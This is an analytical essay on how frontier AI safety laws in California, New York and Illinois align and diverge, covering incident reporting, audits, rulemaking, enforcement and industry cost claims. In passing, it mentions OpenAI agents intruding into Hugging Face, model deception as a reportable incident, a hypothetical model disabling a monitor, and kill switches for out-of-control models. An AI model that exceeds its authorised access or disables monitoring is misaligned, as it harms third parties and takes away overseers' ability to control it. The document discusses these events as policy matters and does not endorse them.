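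PPC Land reports that OpenAI later supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that contained much of what it had asked for. This bill is separate from SB 315. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published and followed a safety protocol and published a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements, or sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation.

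The EU option in SB 3444 is slightly stricter than the one in the letter, because agreeing to be bound is a stronger commitment than merely signing. But the developer also gets much more in return, since it could use a commitment made to an EU regulator to defeat claims by Illinois victims of critical harm, which the bill defines as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass, and the article called its requirements a "very low" bar.

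### What recognition between states would require

Section 25(b) of SB 3444 would also treat a developer as compliant if it complied with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. Neither California nor New York has such a clause. For this recognition to be mutual, the other state would have to accept compliance with Illinois law too.

The clause does not specify who decides whether another state's law is similar enough. No agency would publish a list of approved states, so a court might have to decide after a disaster, when the developer was relying on the clause's protection. New York's approach to federal standards would work better, because an agency decides in advance and must withdraw its approval if the federal standard becomes too weak.

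California and New York would both have to amend their statutes to accept compliance with each other's law. Their clauses allowing a substitute for state incident reporting refer only to federal texts, and under section 1424 of the New York State Senate's text, the state's duties apply in addition to those under other laws. DIGIT can write rules to implement the act, but it probably could not use that power to excuse developers who comply with California's law.

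The legislatures would then have to decide which state's law a developer follows. If the developer could choose, it would presumably pick California's for incident reports, because the deadline is longer. If the choice depended on where the developer has its headquarters, many of the largest developers would follow California's law, and New York's would apply to few of them. The states could avoid this by accepting each other's reports only when they met the shorter deadline, but then California's 15-day deadline would no longer apply in practice to any developer that used the arrangement.

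The two states would also need a rule on enforcement. New York could treat a breach of California's law as a breach of its own, as it does with a designated federal standard, but a developer could still pay penalties in both states. Or New York could leave enforcement to California's attorney general and have no remedy if California did nothing. The agencies would also need to share reports, but SB 53's list of recipients does not clearly include other states.

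The argument for all this is that the laws already use the same definitions, so a second report mostly duplicates the first. The duplicated work may also grow. Crowell cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Mutual recognition would cut the paperwork without taking power from the states, since each could withdraw if the other weakened its law.

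Opponents of mutual recognition can point to the Hugging Face intrusion. A Cal OES official said it did not meet the threshold for a report, but the deception category arguably covered it. If something similar happens after January, DIGIT can interpret the same wording differently. Under mutual recognition, a developer that had satisfied Cal OES might not have to report to New York, and one agency's mistake would apply in both states.

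If several states recognized each other's rules, a developer could satisfy them all by following the weakest one that still counted as similar. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 is too weak to be the national rule. It contrasts SB 53 with the June 2025 version of New York's bill, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that pose unreasonable risks. The rewrite removed those provisions, so the comparison now gives New York little reason to reject California's law unless New York restores them.

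California and New York could get some of the benefit without new legislation. Cal OES and DIGIT each design their own reporting mechanism, and both statutes require the same four facts about an incident, so the agencies could agree on one form that a developer sends to both at the same time. The developer would still have to meet New York's deadline and could still face penalties in both states, and each state would still judge the incident for itself.

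## Keeping the laws aligned after enactment

New York copied California's definitions, but neither statute commits its state to keeping them the same. New York's new regulator can add duties by rule, and either legislature can amend its own law. Even if the text stays the same, the two states' attorneys general can interpret it differently. Other states can also copy the text and alter it, as Illinois did in 2026.

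### What DIGIT can add by rule

Section 1429 of the New York State Senate's text authorises DIGIT to adopt rules that implement the act. It also lets the office "consider" further reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. Examples in the section include requiring more information after a critical safety incident and requiring frontier AI frameworks to be sent to the office, but DIGIT isn't limited to these.

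"Consider" is an odd verb for a power to impose duties, and a developer could argue that it lets DIGIT think about new requirements but leaves creating them to the legislature. The argument is weak, because the section is headed "Rulemaking authority" and an office doesn't need statutory authority just to think about requirements. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White (2026), lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein, also treat the extra requirements as part of the power to issue regulations.

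DIGIT can't change the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, because both are in the statute. It probably can't require a particular safeguard either, since a safeguard is neither a report nor a publication. In September 2026, Hochul said the state could require an AI "kill switch", as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describes this as an emergency mechanism for isolating or shutting down an advanced model that is out of control. DIGIT could perhaps make developers publish whether they have one, but New York would almost certainly need a new statute to make them install one.

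SB 53 gives no California agency a similar power to add duties. Instead, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommends changes to the legislature.

So New York's paperwork can grow without a vote in the legislature. California's thresholds get a regular official review, which could lead to an amendment. Suppose the department recommends raising the computing threshold to 10^27 because so many models now pass 10^26, and California's legislature agrees. SB 53 would no longer cover a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, but New York's law still would, because New York wrote the number into its own statute instead of referring to California's. DIGIT could recommend the same change in its annual report, but the first report is not due until January 2028,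 and New York's legislature would still have to pass a bill.

### What New York has set up so far

Hochul first proposed DIGIT in her State of the State address on 13 January 2026, as a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance". Beyond its work on the RAISE Act, the office would coordinate the state's work on social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026).

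Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the act. The office's first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, who was previously general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which specialises in AI security and compliance. WRFA reports that staff from elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) were already working on the law, along with the state's technology and homeland security agencies.

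The registration portal opened on Tuesday 10 November, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported. The DFS guidance on quarterly summaries, which the National Law Review describes, is a small example of how the laws can diverge. It sets filing dates that California's statute does not contain, though a developer can use the same dates for both states. A rule requiring a technical analysis of every incident a month after the first report would be harder to accommodate, because California has no such requirement and developers would be doing the work for New York alone.

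A new research centre could also influence how New York applies the law. The Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York, started with $30 million from a group of donors and $25 million from the state (SUNY, 2026). The Paypers reports that the centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit.

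The act requires developers to publish their frameworks but not to submit them, unless DIGIT adopts a rule under section 1429 requiring it. The centre can read the published versions, but the act does not mention the centre or require developers to give it access to their models.

The centre's reviews may matter more than the portal in the long run. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, and someone has to decide how much detail is enough. If the centre finds one short paragraph on outside evaluators inadequate, DIGIT could ask for more, and the attorney general could use the review in a lawsuit. Over a few years, New York could come to hold frameworks to a much more demanding standard than California does, even though both statutes list the same ten topics.

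### New statutes in California and New York

California has kept legislating on AI. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) notes that the state enacted a group of AI laws in the preceding months and that Newsom has recommended more.

SB 53 mostly leaves outside checks on AI companies to the companies themselves. Two California measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern such checks. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, would have created a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Legislators later amended both bills, so these descriptions don't establish what the final texts add to SB 53. The amended RAISE Act has neither a certification scheme nor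 a register of auditors. New York's closest counterpart is A11636, the bill that would require large frontier developers to use a third-party verifier.

Hochul has said she will look for ways to build on the RAISE Act, and a kill switch requirement is one possibility. If New York adopted one, it would impose a kind of duty that California rejected. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

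### One text read by different officials and courts

On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) explains that the unit will also develop policy proposals and give technical help to the office's other investigations. According to Legal 500, it appears to be the first state enforcement team that works only on AI. The office was still hiring lawyers for it in late November, so the unit may not be able to do much on 1 January.

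James is also looking for evidence from inside the companies. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes an alert in which she asks workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a confidential portal. A safety researcher in San Francisco could use the portal, but SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover reports to another state's officials.

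New York has its own specialists and sources, so it could easily reach different conclusions from California about the same conduct. Both states require a developer to report a model's deception if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". If a model disabled a monitor for an hour and did nothing else, California's attorney general might decide that this didn't show a material increase in risk, while New York's might sue the developer for failing to report it. If a New York court agreed that the developer should have reported it, developers would have to report such events in New York but wouldn't know whether they had to in California.

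If New York and California courts interpret the same words differently, the US Supreme Court would not normally settle the difference unless a federal question is involved, because each state's highest court has the last word on its own statutes. Courts may also rarely rule on what the shared words mean, since private citizens can't sue under the New York act and companies often settle with attorneys general. The agencies' informal advice and the cases the attorneys general choose to bring will probably matter more than court rulings.

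Attorneys general can also sue AI companies under older laws. According to Legal 500, a few states have filed or are considering actions over AI agents that intruded into other companies' websites, and attorneys general have generally relied on consumer protection law in such cases. A state can therefore act on an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion without a law like SB 53, and it can sue over something SB 53 would not require the developer to report. Thirteen new state attorneys general take office in January 2027, and some of them campaigned on AI safety.

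### What Illinois copied

Illinois SB 315 is the best evidence so far of what happens when a third state copies the text. The bill dated from January 2025, and its Senate sponsor filed the first of four amendments on 11 May 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. Legislators could move this quickly partly because most of the text already existed.

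The Illinois General Assembly's text uses the same thresholds for computing and revenue, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. It takes some duties from California and others from New York:

| Duty in Illinois | Closest model | Start | What Illinois changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | SB 53 | 1 January 2028 | Same ten topics, with California's verb "approaches" and without New York's "in detail" |
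| Transparency report | Both | 1 January 2027 | Large developers must provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format |
| Incident report within 72 hours | New York | 1 January 2027 | Goes to the attorney general as well as the state's emergency management agency |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Both | 1 January 2027 | No important change |
| Disclosure statement and fee | New York | 1 January 2027 | Renewal every year instead of every two years |
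| Whistleblower protections | SB 53 | 1 January 2027 | Also cover reports to the Illinois agency; employees can use a state hotline |
| Independent audit | None | 1 January 2028 at the earliest | New duty |
| Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million | New York | 1 January 2027 | Also apply to a missed audit |

The drafters even copied a mistake. Section 18 of the Illinois act repeats New York's undefined term "large frontier model".

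Illinois also fixed problems in New York's law. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident starts only when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred, which avoids the argument over New York's two possible starting points. Its freedom of information exemption for internal-use reports cites the correct section, unlike New York's.

A few small changes in Illinois's wording could cause trouble. California and New York define a frontier developer partly by the computing power it "intends to use", so the definition clearly counts what is planned for the whole training run. Illinois omits those words and covers a person who "initiates the training of" a frontier model using enough computing power. A company halfway through its first large run would therefore have a better argument in Illinois that it isn't covered yet. For a company that is already large,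 this affects whether it has to file a disclosure statement before the run finishes.

Section 35 of the act stops Illinois cities and counties from regulating frontier models, but it doesn't cover other AI. Chicago could still pass an ordinance on, for example, software that landlords use to screen tenants, as long as the software didn't involve a frontier model. Dharia and colleagues describe the section more broadly, as preempting local AI regulation.

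### The Illinois audits

SB 315's main addition is the annual independent audit. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Morrison Foerster calls these safety audits of frontier models, which could suggest that an auditor tests whether a model is dangerous, but the statute's requirement is narrower.

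Part of the audit comes close to examining safety, because section 10 requires a developer to follow its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework to test before every release whether a model can help with biological weapons, the auditor should check that the developer ran the test, but doesn't have to decide whether the test was good. In the report, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority.

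The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can make it read sensitive documents on company premises and forbid it to take notes. These limits protect secrets, but without notes, the auditor will find it harder to prove later that the developer misled it.

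Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general.

Publication could make the audit useful in New York and California, neither of which requires one. Most developers will probably use one framework in all three states. If an Illinois auditor finds that a company skipped a test it promised in its framework, the company has probably also violated SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, and the attorney general's office in either state can read about it.

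### When the Illinois duties start

Sources give different dates for the signing and for the start of the duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says that Governor Pritzker signed the bill on 7 July 2026, but Skadden, Morrison Foerster and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* give 6 July. Capitol News Illinois reports that he signed it on a Monday, and 6 July was a Monday.

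The start dates matter more to a developer. The Paypers reports that SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits, but doesn't mention that the audits start later. Greenberg Traurig writes that many of the substantive obligations begin in 2028, but in the statute only the framework and the audit have a 2028 date. A developer that waited until 2028 could miss a transparency report, an incident report or its disclosure statement in 2027.

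The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For example, a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would become a large developer on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would begin on 1 April.

Because the dates are staggered, in 2027 a large developer must summarise in its transparency report the risk assessments it made under its frontier AI framework, although Illinois doesn't yet require it to have one. In practice, it will already have a framework for California. The Illinois act's penalty for breaking "its own frontier AI framework" has no delayed date, so the state's attorney general could try to enforce that framework a year early. The developer would argue that its duty to follow a framework in Illinois starts in 2028, and a court would probably agree.

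### Utah and other bills

The idea can appeal to Republicans too. In Utah, Republican State Representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with duties much like SB 53's, covering published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that he withdrew it earlier in the year and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

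The new version may include audits. Fiefia said that Utah's lawmakers were discussing whether to make them mandatory and how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors. Illinois lets companies select and pay their auditors, and relies on its rules about financial interests to prevent conflicts. If Utah has a state agency choose the auditor instead, a developer might need two audits of nearly the same framework.

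Illinois also had other bills before it. SB 3312, which has the same title as SB 315, is closer to SB 53 than SB 315 is in two respects. It would have a state department recommend updates to the definitions, and it would create a consortium to build a public computing resource called ILCompute, much like California's CalCompute. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* would combine audits of large frontier developers with child-safety rules for chatbots, and would let the attorney general make rules. SB 315, which Illinois enacted, has no chatbot rules or computing consortium, so it stays closer to the core provisions that California and New York share.

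### What holds the laws together

Because the laws share text, legislators can easily keep them aligned. If California improves a definition, New York and Illinois can copy the new sentence without reworking the rest of their laws. But each state has to pass a bill every time, and may not do so.

In their annual reports, California's department, DIGIT and the Illinois agency will each recommend legal changes to their own legislature. They could help keep the laws aligned by agreeing on what to recommend. But the reports start in different years, and the first Illinois report is due by 1 January 2029, when California's department should be on its third. Neither New York nor Illinois requires its agency to consult another state before making recommendations.

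The agencies' powers to share information are uneven. Illinois copied California's narrow list of who can receive incident reports, rather than New York's broad one. New York's DIGIT can send its reports to Illinois, but Illinois may not be able to share its own with DIGIT. All three states can share reports with the federal government, so a federal agency could have more of them than any one state.

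State attorneys general often coordinate, and companies can face simultaneous investigations in several states, according to Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2*. If California, New York and Illinois jointly investigated the same incident, they would have a strong incentive to agree on what the shared definition means, because the company would cite any disagreement against them. Their agreement would guide developers until a court ruled, though it would not bind the court.

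Legislators have looser networks. Fiefia described state lawmakers as working across party lines on AI safety, and Capitol News Illinois described the signing of SB 315 as part of a push for a "state-driven national framework". These contacts spread both the common text and ideas for changing it. A sponsor gets little credit for passing an exact copy of another state's law. New York's sponsors advertised their shorter deadline and higher penalties as improvements on SB 53, and Illinois then kept both and added audits. If Utah follows this pattern, it will probably add something too.

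Companies, however, push for alignment. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) praised New York's alignment with California and said, "That coordination matters." A large developer would rather lobby each new state to adopt a law it already knows than learn a different one, which helps explain why the definitions have barely changed even as the duties have grown.

None of this legally binds the states to keep their laws aligned. Neither the New York nor the Illinois act sets up a joint body or delays new duties until other states adopt them, although Hochul called the New York and California laws a "unified benchmark". The states could bind themselves with an interstate compact, a contract that each state enacts as a statute and normally cannot change alone. They would have to agree on one deadline and decide whether to require audits, and Congress might have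 to consent. A compact would also take away each legislature's freedom to go further than the others, which New York and Illinois have both just used.

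## Does convergence answer the patchwork objection?

Critics who raise the patchwork objection say that state AI laws impose conflicting duties, that companies have to pay for the same work twice, that the rules change unpredictably, and that one or two large states set policy for the whole country. New York's rewrite answers the claim about conflict well and the claim about duplicated costs fairly well. It does little about unpredictability, and in some ways it strengthens the complaint about large states.

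### What interested parties said

Hochul called the two laws a "unified benchmark", and the large developers broadly agreed. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic both indicated to the *New York Times* that similar laws in two large state economies were good for AI policy. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, still preferred a single federal standard but called the combination "a big step in the right direction". Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president helps fund, had called the earlier version of New York's bill a "clear example" of patchwork legislation.

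After Illinois passed its law, Lehane (2026) went further in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He argued that states could create a "de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another, with three core elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Only Illinois requires the audits, so California and New York would have to add that requirement to match the standard he described.

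American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* thanked Hochul for her amendments but complained that the act still "adds to a growing patchwork" that small developers must navigate. The law firm Wiley Rein, in an article on Mondaq, concluded that New York had created "another unique state standard", though it also said that the framework and transparency report requirements use California's language. New York's standard is a unique combination of duties, most of which exist elsewhere.

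The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December 2026 that preemption was not a goal in itself. "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" he said, as Keith reports. Three states now have frontier safety laws with nearly the same definitions, which provides a good deal of harmony but not a national approach.

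### Do any of the duties conflict?

Two laws conflict in the strict sense when a company can't obey one without breaking the other. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't appear to conflict in this way. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline, and a framework detailed enough for New York will satisfy California. New York's disclosure statement and California's whistleblower rules have no counterpart in the other state, so they create no conflict.

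Suppose an employee uses the anonymous channel that California requires to reveal that a model has been deceiving the company. The company may then have a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. If so, it must report to DIGIT within 72 hours without exposing the employee. It can do both because the report doesn't have to mention who raised the alarm.

The closest thing to a real conflict is New York's requirement that developers send DIGIT copies of their federal incident reports, which may contain classified information. But a developer can avoid sending these copies by using New York's own form, and no agency has designated a federal standard yet.

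CCIA's complaints from before the rewrite show how much the alignment removed. Its *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) compared SB 53 with New York's June 2025 bill. CCIA objected that New York required safeguards without defining what counted as adequate, and it listed differences in harm thresholds, reporting deadlines and penalties. It also noted that only California planned a public computing resource, CalCompute.

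The rewrite of the RAISE Act removed the safeguards requirement, adopted California's harm threshold and cut the penalties, so that the penalty for a first violation now matches California's. The two laws still have different reporting deadlines, and only California's includes CalCompute, though that imposes no duty on developers. CCIA described New York's old threshold as "more stringent", but it was less stringent, because a threshold of 100 casualties covers fewer disasters than California's threshold of 50.

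Even before the rewrite, none of these differences made it impossible to obey both laws. A developer could have obeyed New York's bar on dangerous releases by withholding the model, since SB 53 has never required anyone to release one. Critics argue more persuasively that a company shouldn't have to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere just to avoid breaking it somewhere. That concern was serious when New York proposed to ban some releases, but it is much less serious now that the strictest rule is a shorter reporting deadline.

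Strict conflicts may well exist elsewhere in technology law. Schruers' example was online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. An equivalent conflict in frontier AI law would arise if one state required a developer to publish its full test results on biological weapons and another required it to keep them secret. California, New York and Illinois avoid this problem by allowing redactions.

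### What the second law costs

There appears to be no published estimate of what SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cost a frontier developer, either separately or together. The figures opponents cite are for other kinds of law. Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output because of its SB 205. That law concerns discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. It applies to many ordinary businesses that use AI, so its projected cost is no guide to what a handful of frontier developers would spend on safety documents.

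New York has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the act, and large developers must pay for its administration, so this figure is a rough estimate of the direct costs. If one company with $500 million in revenue paid the entire amount, it would spend about 2% of its revenue. In practice, several companies will share the cost, and some of them are much larger.

The cost of staff time is harder to estimate, but New York's copying of SB 53 reduces it because a developer can use one framework, one transparency report and mostly the same incident report in both states. Morrison Foerster cautiously describes the rewrite as "potentially easing some multistate compliance challenges". Companies still need lawyers to check the differences and file with both agencies.

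The safety work itself probably costs far more than the second set of filings. In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing. A company pays most of that cost once, however many states require the safeguards, so a single federal law with the same duties would save very little of it.

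OpenAI's request also makes it harder to believe that the current laws overwhelm large developers with paperwork, since an overwhelmed company would hardly ask one of the states for more. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, offered Quiroz-Gutierrez a less generous explanation for the request. He said new requirements could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller competitors would struggle to afford the staff and technology. He added that the protections might be necessary anyway.

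Small developers are the critics' best example of the cost problem. OpenAI told Newsom in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The two laws largely avoid this problem because they don't cover start-ups that only build on other companies' models, and they give smaller frontier developers lighter duties. The American Innovators Network's complaint therefore applies to few companies now. It will apply to more if training at this scale becomes cheap while the computing threshold stays the same.

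Alignment does much less to reduce the cost of breaking the rules. A developer can use the same report in every state, but each state can penalize it separately for not publishing that report. Releasing three models without transparency reports could therefore cost a large developer up to $10 million in California and New York combined. Illinois's penalties match New York's, so the total could reach $17 million with all three laws in force.

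### What the 1,134 bills were

People who describe a patchwork often begin with the number of bills. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counted 1,134 state bills "to regulate AI" introduced in 2025, of which states had enacted 131. Its data came from a list by the National Conference of State Legislatures, last updated on 10 July 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 that September and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, so neither can be among the 131.

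Most of the bills on lists like this do not regulate AI companies. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorted 1,033 bills tracked by NCSL and found that about 70% set no obligation on industry. Many of these dealt with matters such as public spending, studies, or the use of AI by government agencies and schools. The paper's narrower list contained 210 bills that could affect industry, and only 2.9% of those concerned frontier or foundation models.

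MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 136 enacted laws and found that 110 placed no mandate on private companies that develop AI or use it in their business. Nearly half of the 136 dealt with deepfakes. Of the 26 that imposed such mandates, SB 53 was the only one on frontier safety. Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, covered three years and found a similarly small share.

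| Source | Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Laws with duties for private AI developers or users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | 2025, up to 10 July | 1,134 | 131 | Not counted separately |
| MultiState | 2025, up to 21 November | 1,136 | 136 | 26 |
| Hayden | 2023 to 2025 | Not counted | 276 | 33, in 12 states |

Hayden was answering David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who had cited 1,200 bills and described fifty states "going in fifty different directions". Hayden's count is a good reply, but he goes too far in concluding that the laws reflect a consensus. Two states can share a worry about chatbots and still write rules that are hard to comply with at the same time. His memo also describes the RAISE Act as banning dangerous releases, although the rewrite Hochul had signed the month before did not include that ban.

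Three states have frontier safety laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026), a chart from February, listed only the California and New York laws under frontier models, and Illinois added its own in July.

CCIA could reply that its members do more than train frontier models. The same company may sell a chatbot, an image generator and software for hospitals, and each product can fall under different state laws. The company also has to track bills that never pass, because it can't know which ones will. Both points are fair, but they concern state AI law in general, and rewriting the RAISE Act could not have made chatbot laws more uniform.

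### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $39 billion would come from cheaper contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years, and it found in its own research that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive. It assumes that uniform national rules would increase adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 3% gain in productivity, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

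The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts with an estimate from Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5% by 2035. That would be about $660 billion in 2035 alone. CCIA phases in this growth over the decade and assumes the government collects 17.3% of the additional output in tax.

Penn Wharton was estimating the effect of AI, but CCIA attributes the entire gain to preemption. This would make sense only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. It is also inconsistent with the first half of CCIA's own calculation, where preemption increases adoption by only a fifth. If preemption added a fifth to the Penn Wharton gain, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion. Even that figure would depend on the 20% increase in adoption, for which CCIA offers no evidence.

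The total also depends heavily on which studies CCIA chooses. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the saving at up to $269 billion. That was $65 billion from contracts, assuming AI made workers 25% more productive, and $204 billion in tax revenue, based on a different growth forecast. The later version lowered the contract savings and nearly tripled the tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions and is not an independent estimate.

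Neither calculation measures how much state laws differ, which is the most important flaw for judging the alignment. If all fifty states adopted SB 53 word for word and repealed every other AI law, CCIA's method would still produce the same saving from preemption. It can't show how much New York saved companies by copying California, or how much the remaining differences cost them.

CCIA calls the estimate conservative because other forecasters expect AI to add trillions of dollars a year to the economy. A larger gain from AI would mean more money is at stake, but it would not show how much of that gain depends on preemption. CCIA's explanation of how state laws could slow adoption is more convincing. Companies might delay a product while they build state-specific features, or insurers might charge more because of the legal risk. This could easily happen with hiring or medical software. It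 is less likely with SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, because neither requires a developer to build a different model for each state.

### Do the rules change unpredictably?

The alignment does not answer this part of the objection. Illinois enacted its audit requirement just over three months after Hochul signed the rewrite, and DIGIT can add reporting duties by rule. Companies that praise the alignment can also disrupt it. In his July post, Lehane warned that without discipline states risked "policy creep". About five weeks later, OpenAI asked California to add monitoring and security duties. If California agrees, its law will differ from New York's and Illinois's until they adopt the same changes.

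So far, however, the changes have followed a pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, compares the three enacted laws with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and with international rules. It finds that they all share the same core requirements for developers to assess risks, reduce them, and publish a safety framework. Stricter proposals have mostly failed. A company that already prepares for these core requirements will probably find at least part of the next state's law familiar.

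Audits have been harder to predict. California legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois later enacted such a requirement. Michigan's bill would also require outside evaluation, while the Massachusetts bill would only make developers disclose whether they had used an outside evaluator. A company following these debates could have guessed that some state would eventually require audits, but not which state or when. Apparently settled questions can also reopen. In an analysis running to June 2026, CSIS found that compulsory shutdown mechanisms had lost support, but in September Hochul raised the possibility of requiring a kill switch.

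Legislators have at least given companies time to prepare. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, and the amended RAISE Act takes effect nine months after Hochul signed it. Illinois allowed nearly eighteen months before the first audit duties begin. New interpretations of a law are more dangerous for a company than new laws, because an attorney general can adopt one in a lawsuit about something the company has already done.

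Federal policy isn't necessarily steadier than state law. CSIS describes how the White House considered government review of powerful models before release, then settled on a voluntary arrangement. On 12 June 2026, the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. None of the three state laws has changed who can use a model so abruptly. Supporters of a national rule could fairly reply that these were executive decisions, that a federal statute would be harder to change, and that one unpredictable government is easier to follow than several.

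### Do a few large states set national policy?

New York increased California's influence by copying SB 53. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the rewrite of the RAISE Act "a remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", the tendency of California's rules to spread elsewhere. Opponents had feared this influence. Before SB 53 became law, the Bloomberg Government commentary *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* warned that California could "effectively dictate AI policy for the rest of the country".

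OpenAI has openly made this its strategy. In a POLITICO interview that the advocacy group Encode reproduces in part, Lehane said the company wanted to "use a bunch of the big states" to create a national standard in practice. People in the other states therefore have grounds to complain that they didn't elect the legislators who wrote the standard, and that one of the companies it regulates is helping to choose which states adopt it.

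Some opponents see the copying itself as the danger. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* argues that the worst ideas in state AI bills are spreading from one legislature to the next. Making the laws more consistent will not satisfy someone who thinks a rule is bad, because ten identical copies of a bad rule do more harm than one. This is an objection to what the laws require, and it would also apply to a bad federal law.

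How much the large states' power matters to people elsewhere depends on what their laws require. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. Someone in Texas can use the same models as before and can also read the developer's framework. New York's original bar on dangerous releases would have affected Texans much more, because a company that withheld a model from New York might not have released it anywhere. By aligning its law with SB 53, New York extended California's influence but dropped the provision that would have most limited which models people in other states could use.

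Courts may also limit how far a state's laws can reach. The dormant Commerce Clause doctrine lets them strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the RAISE Act may be more likely than SB 53 to survive a challenge on these grounds, because it covers only models with a link to New York. That requirement does little to narrow the law's reach in practice, since a model released nationwide will almost always have such a link.

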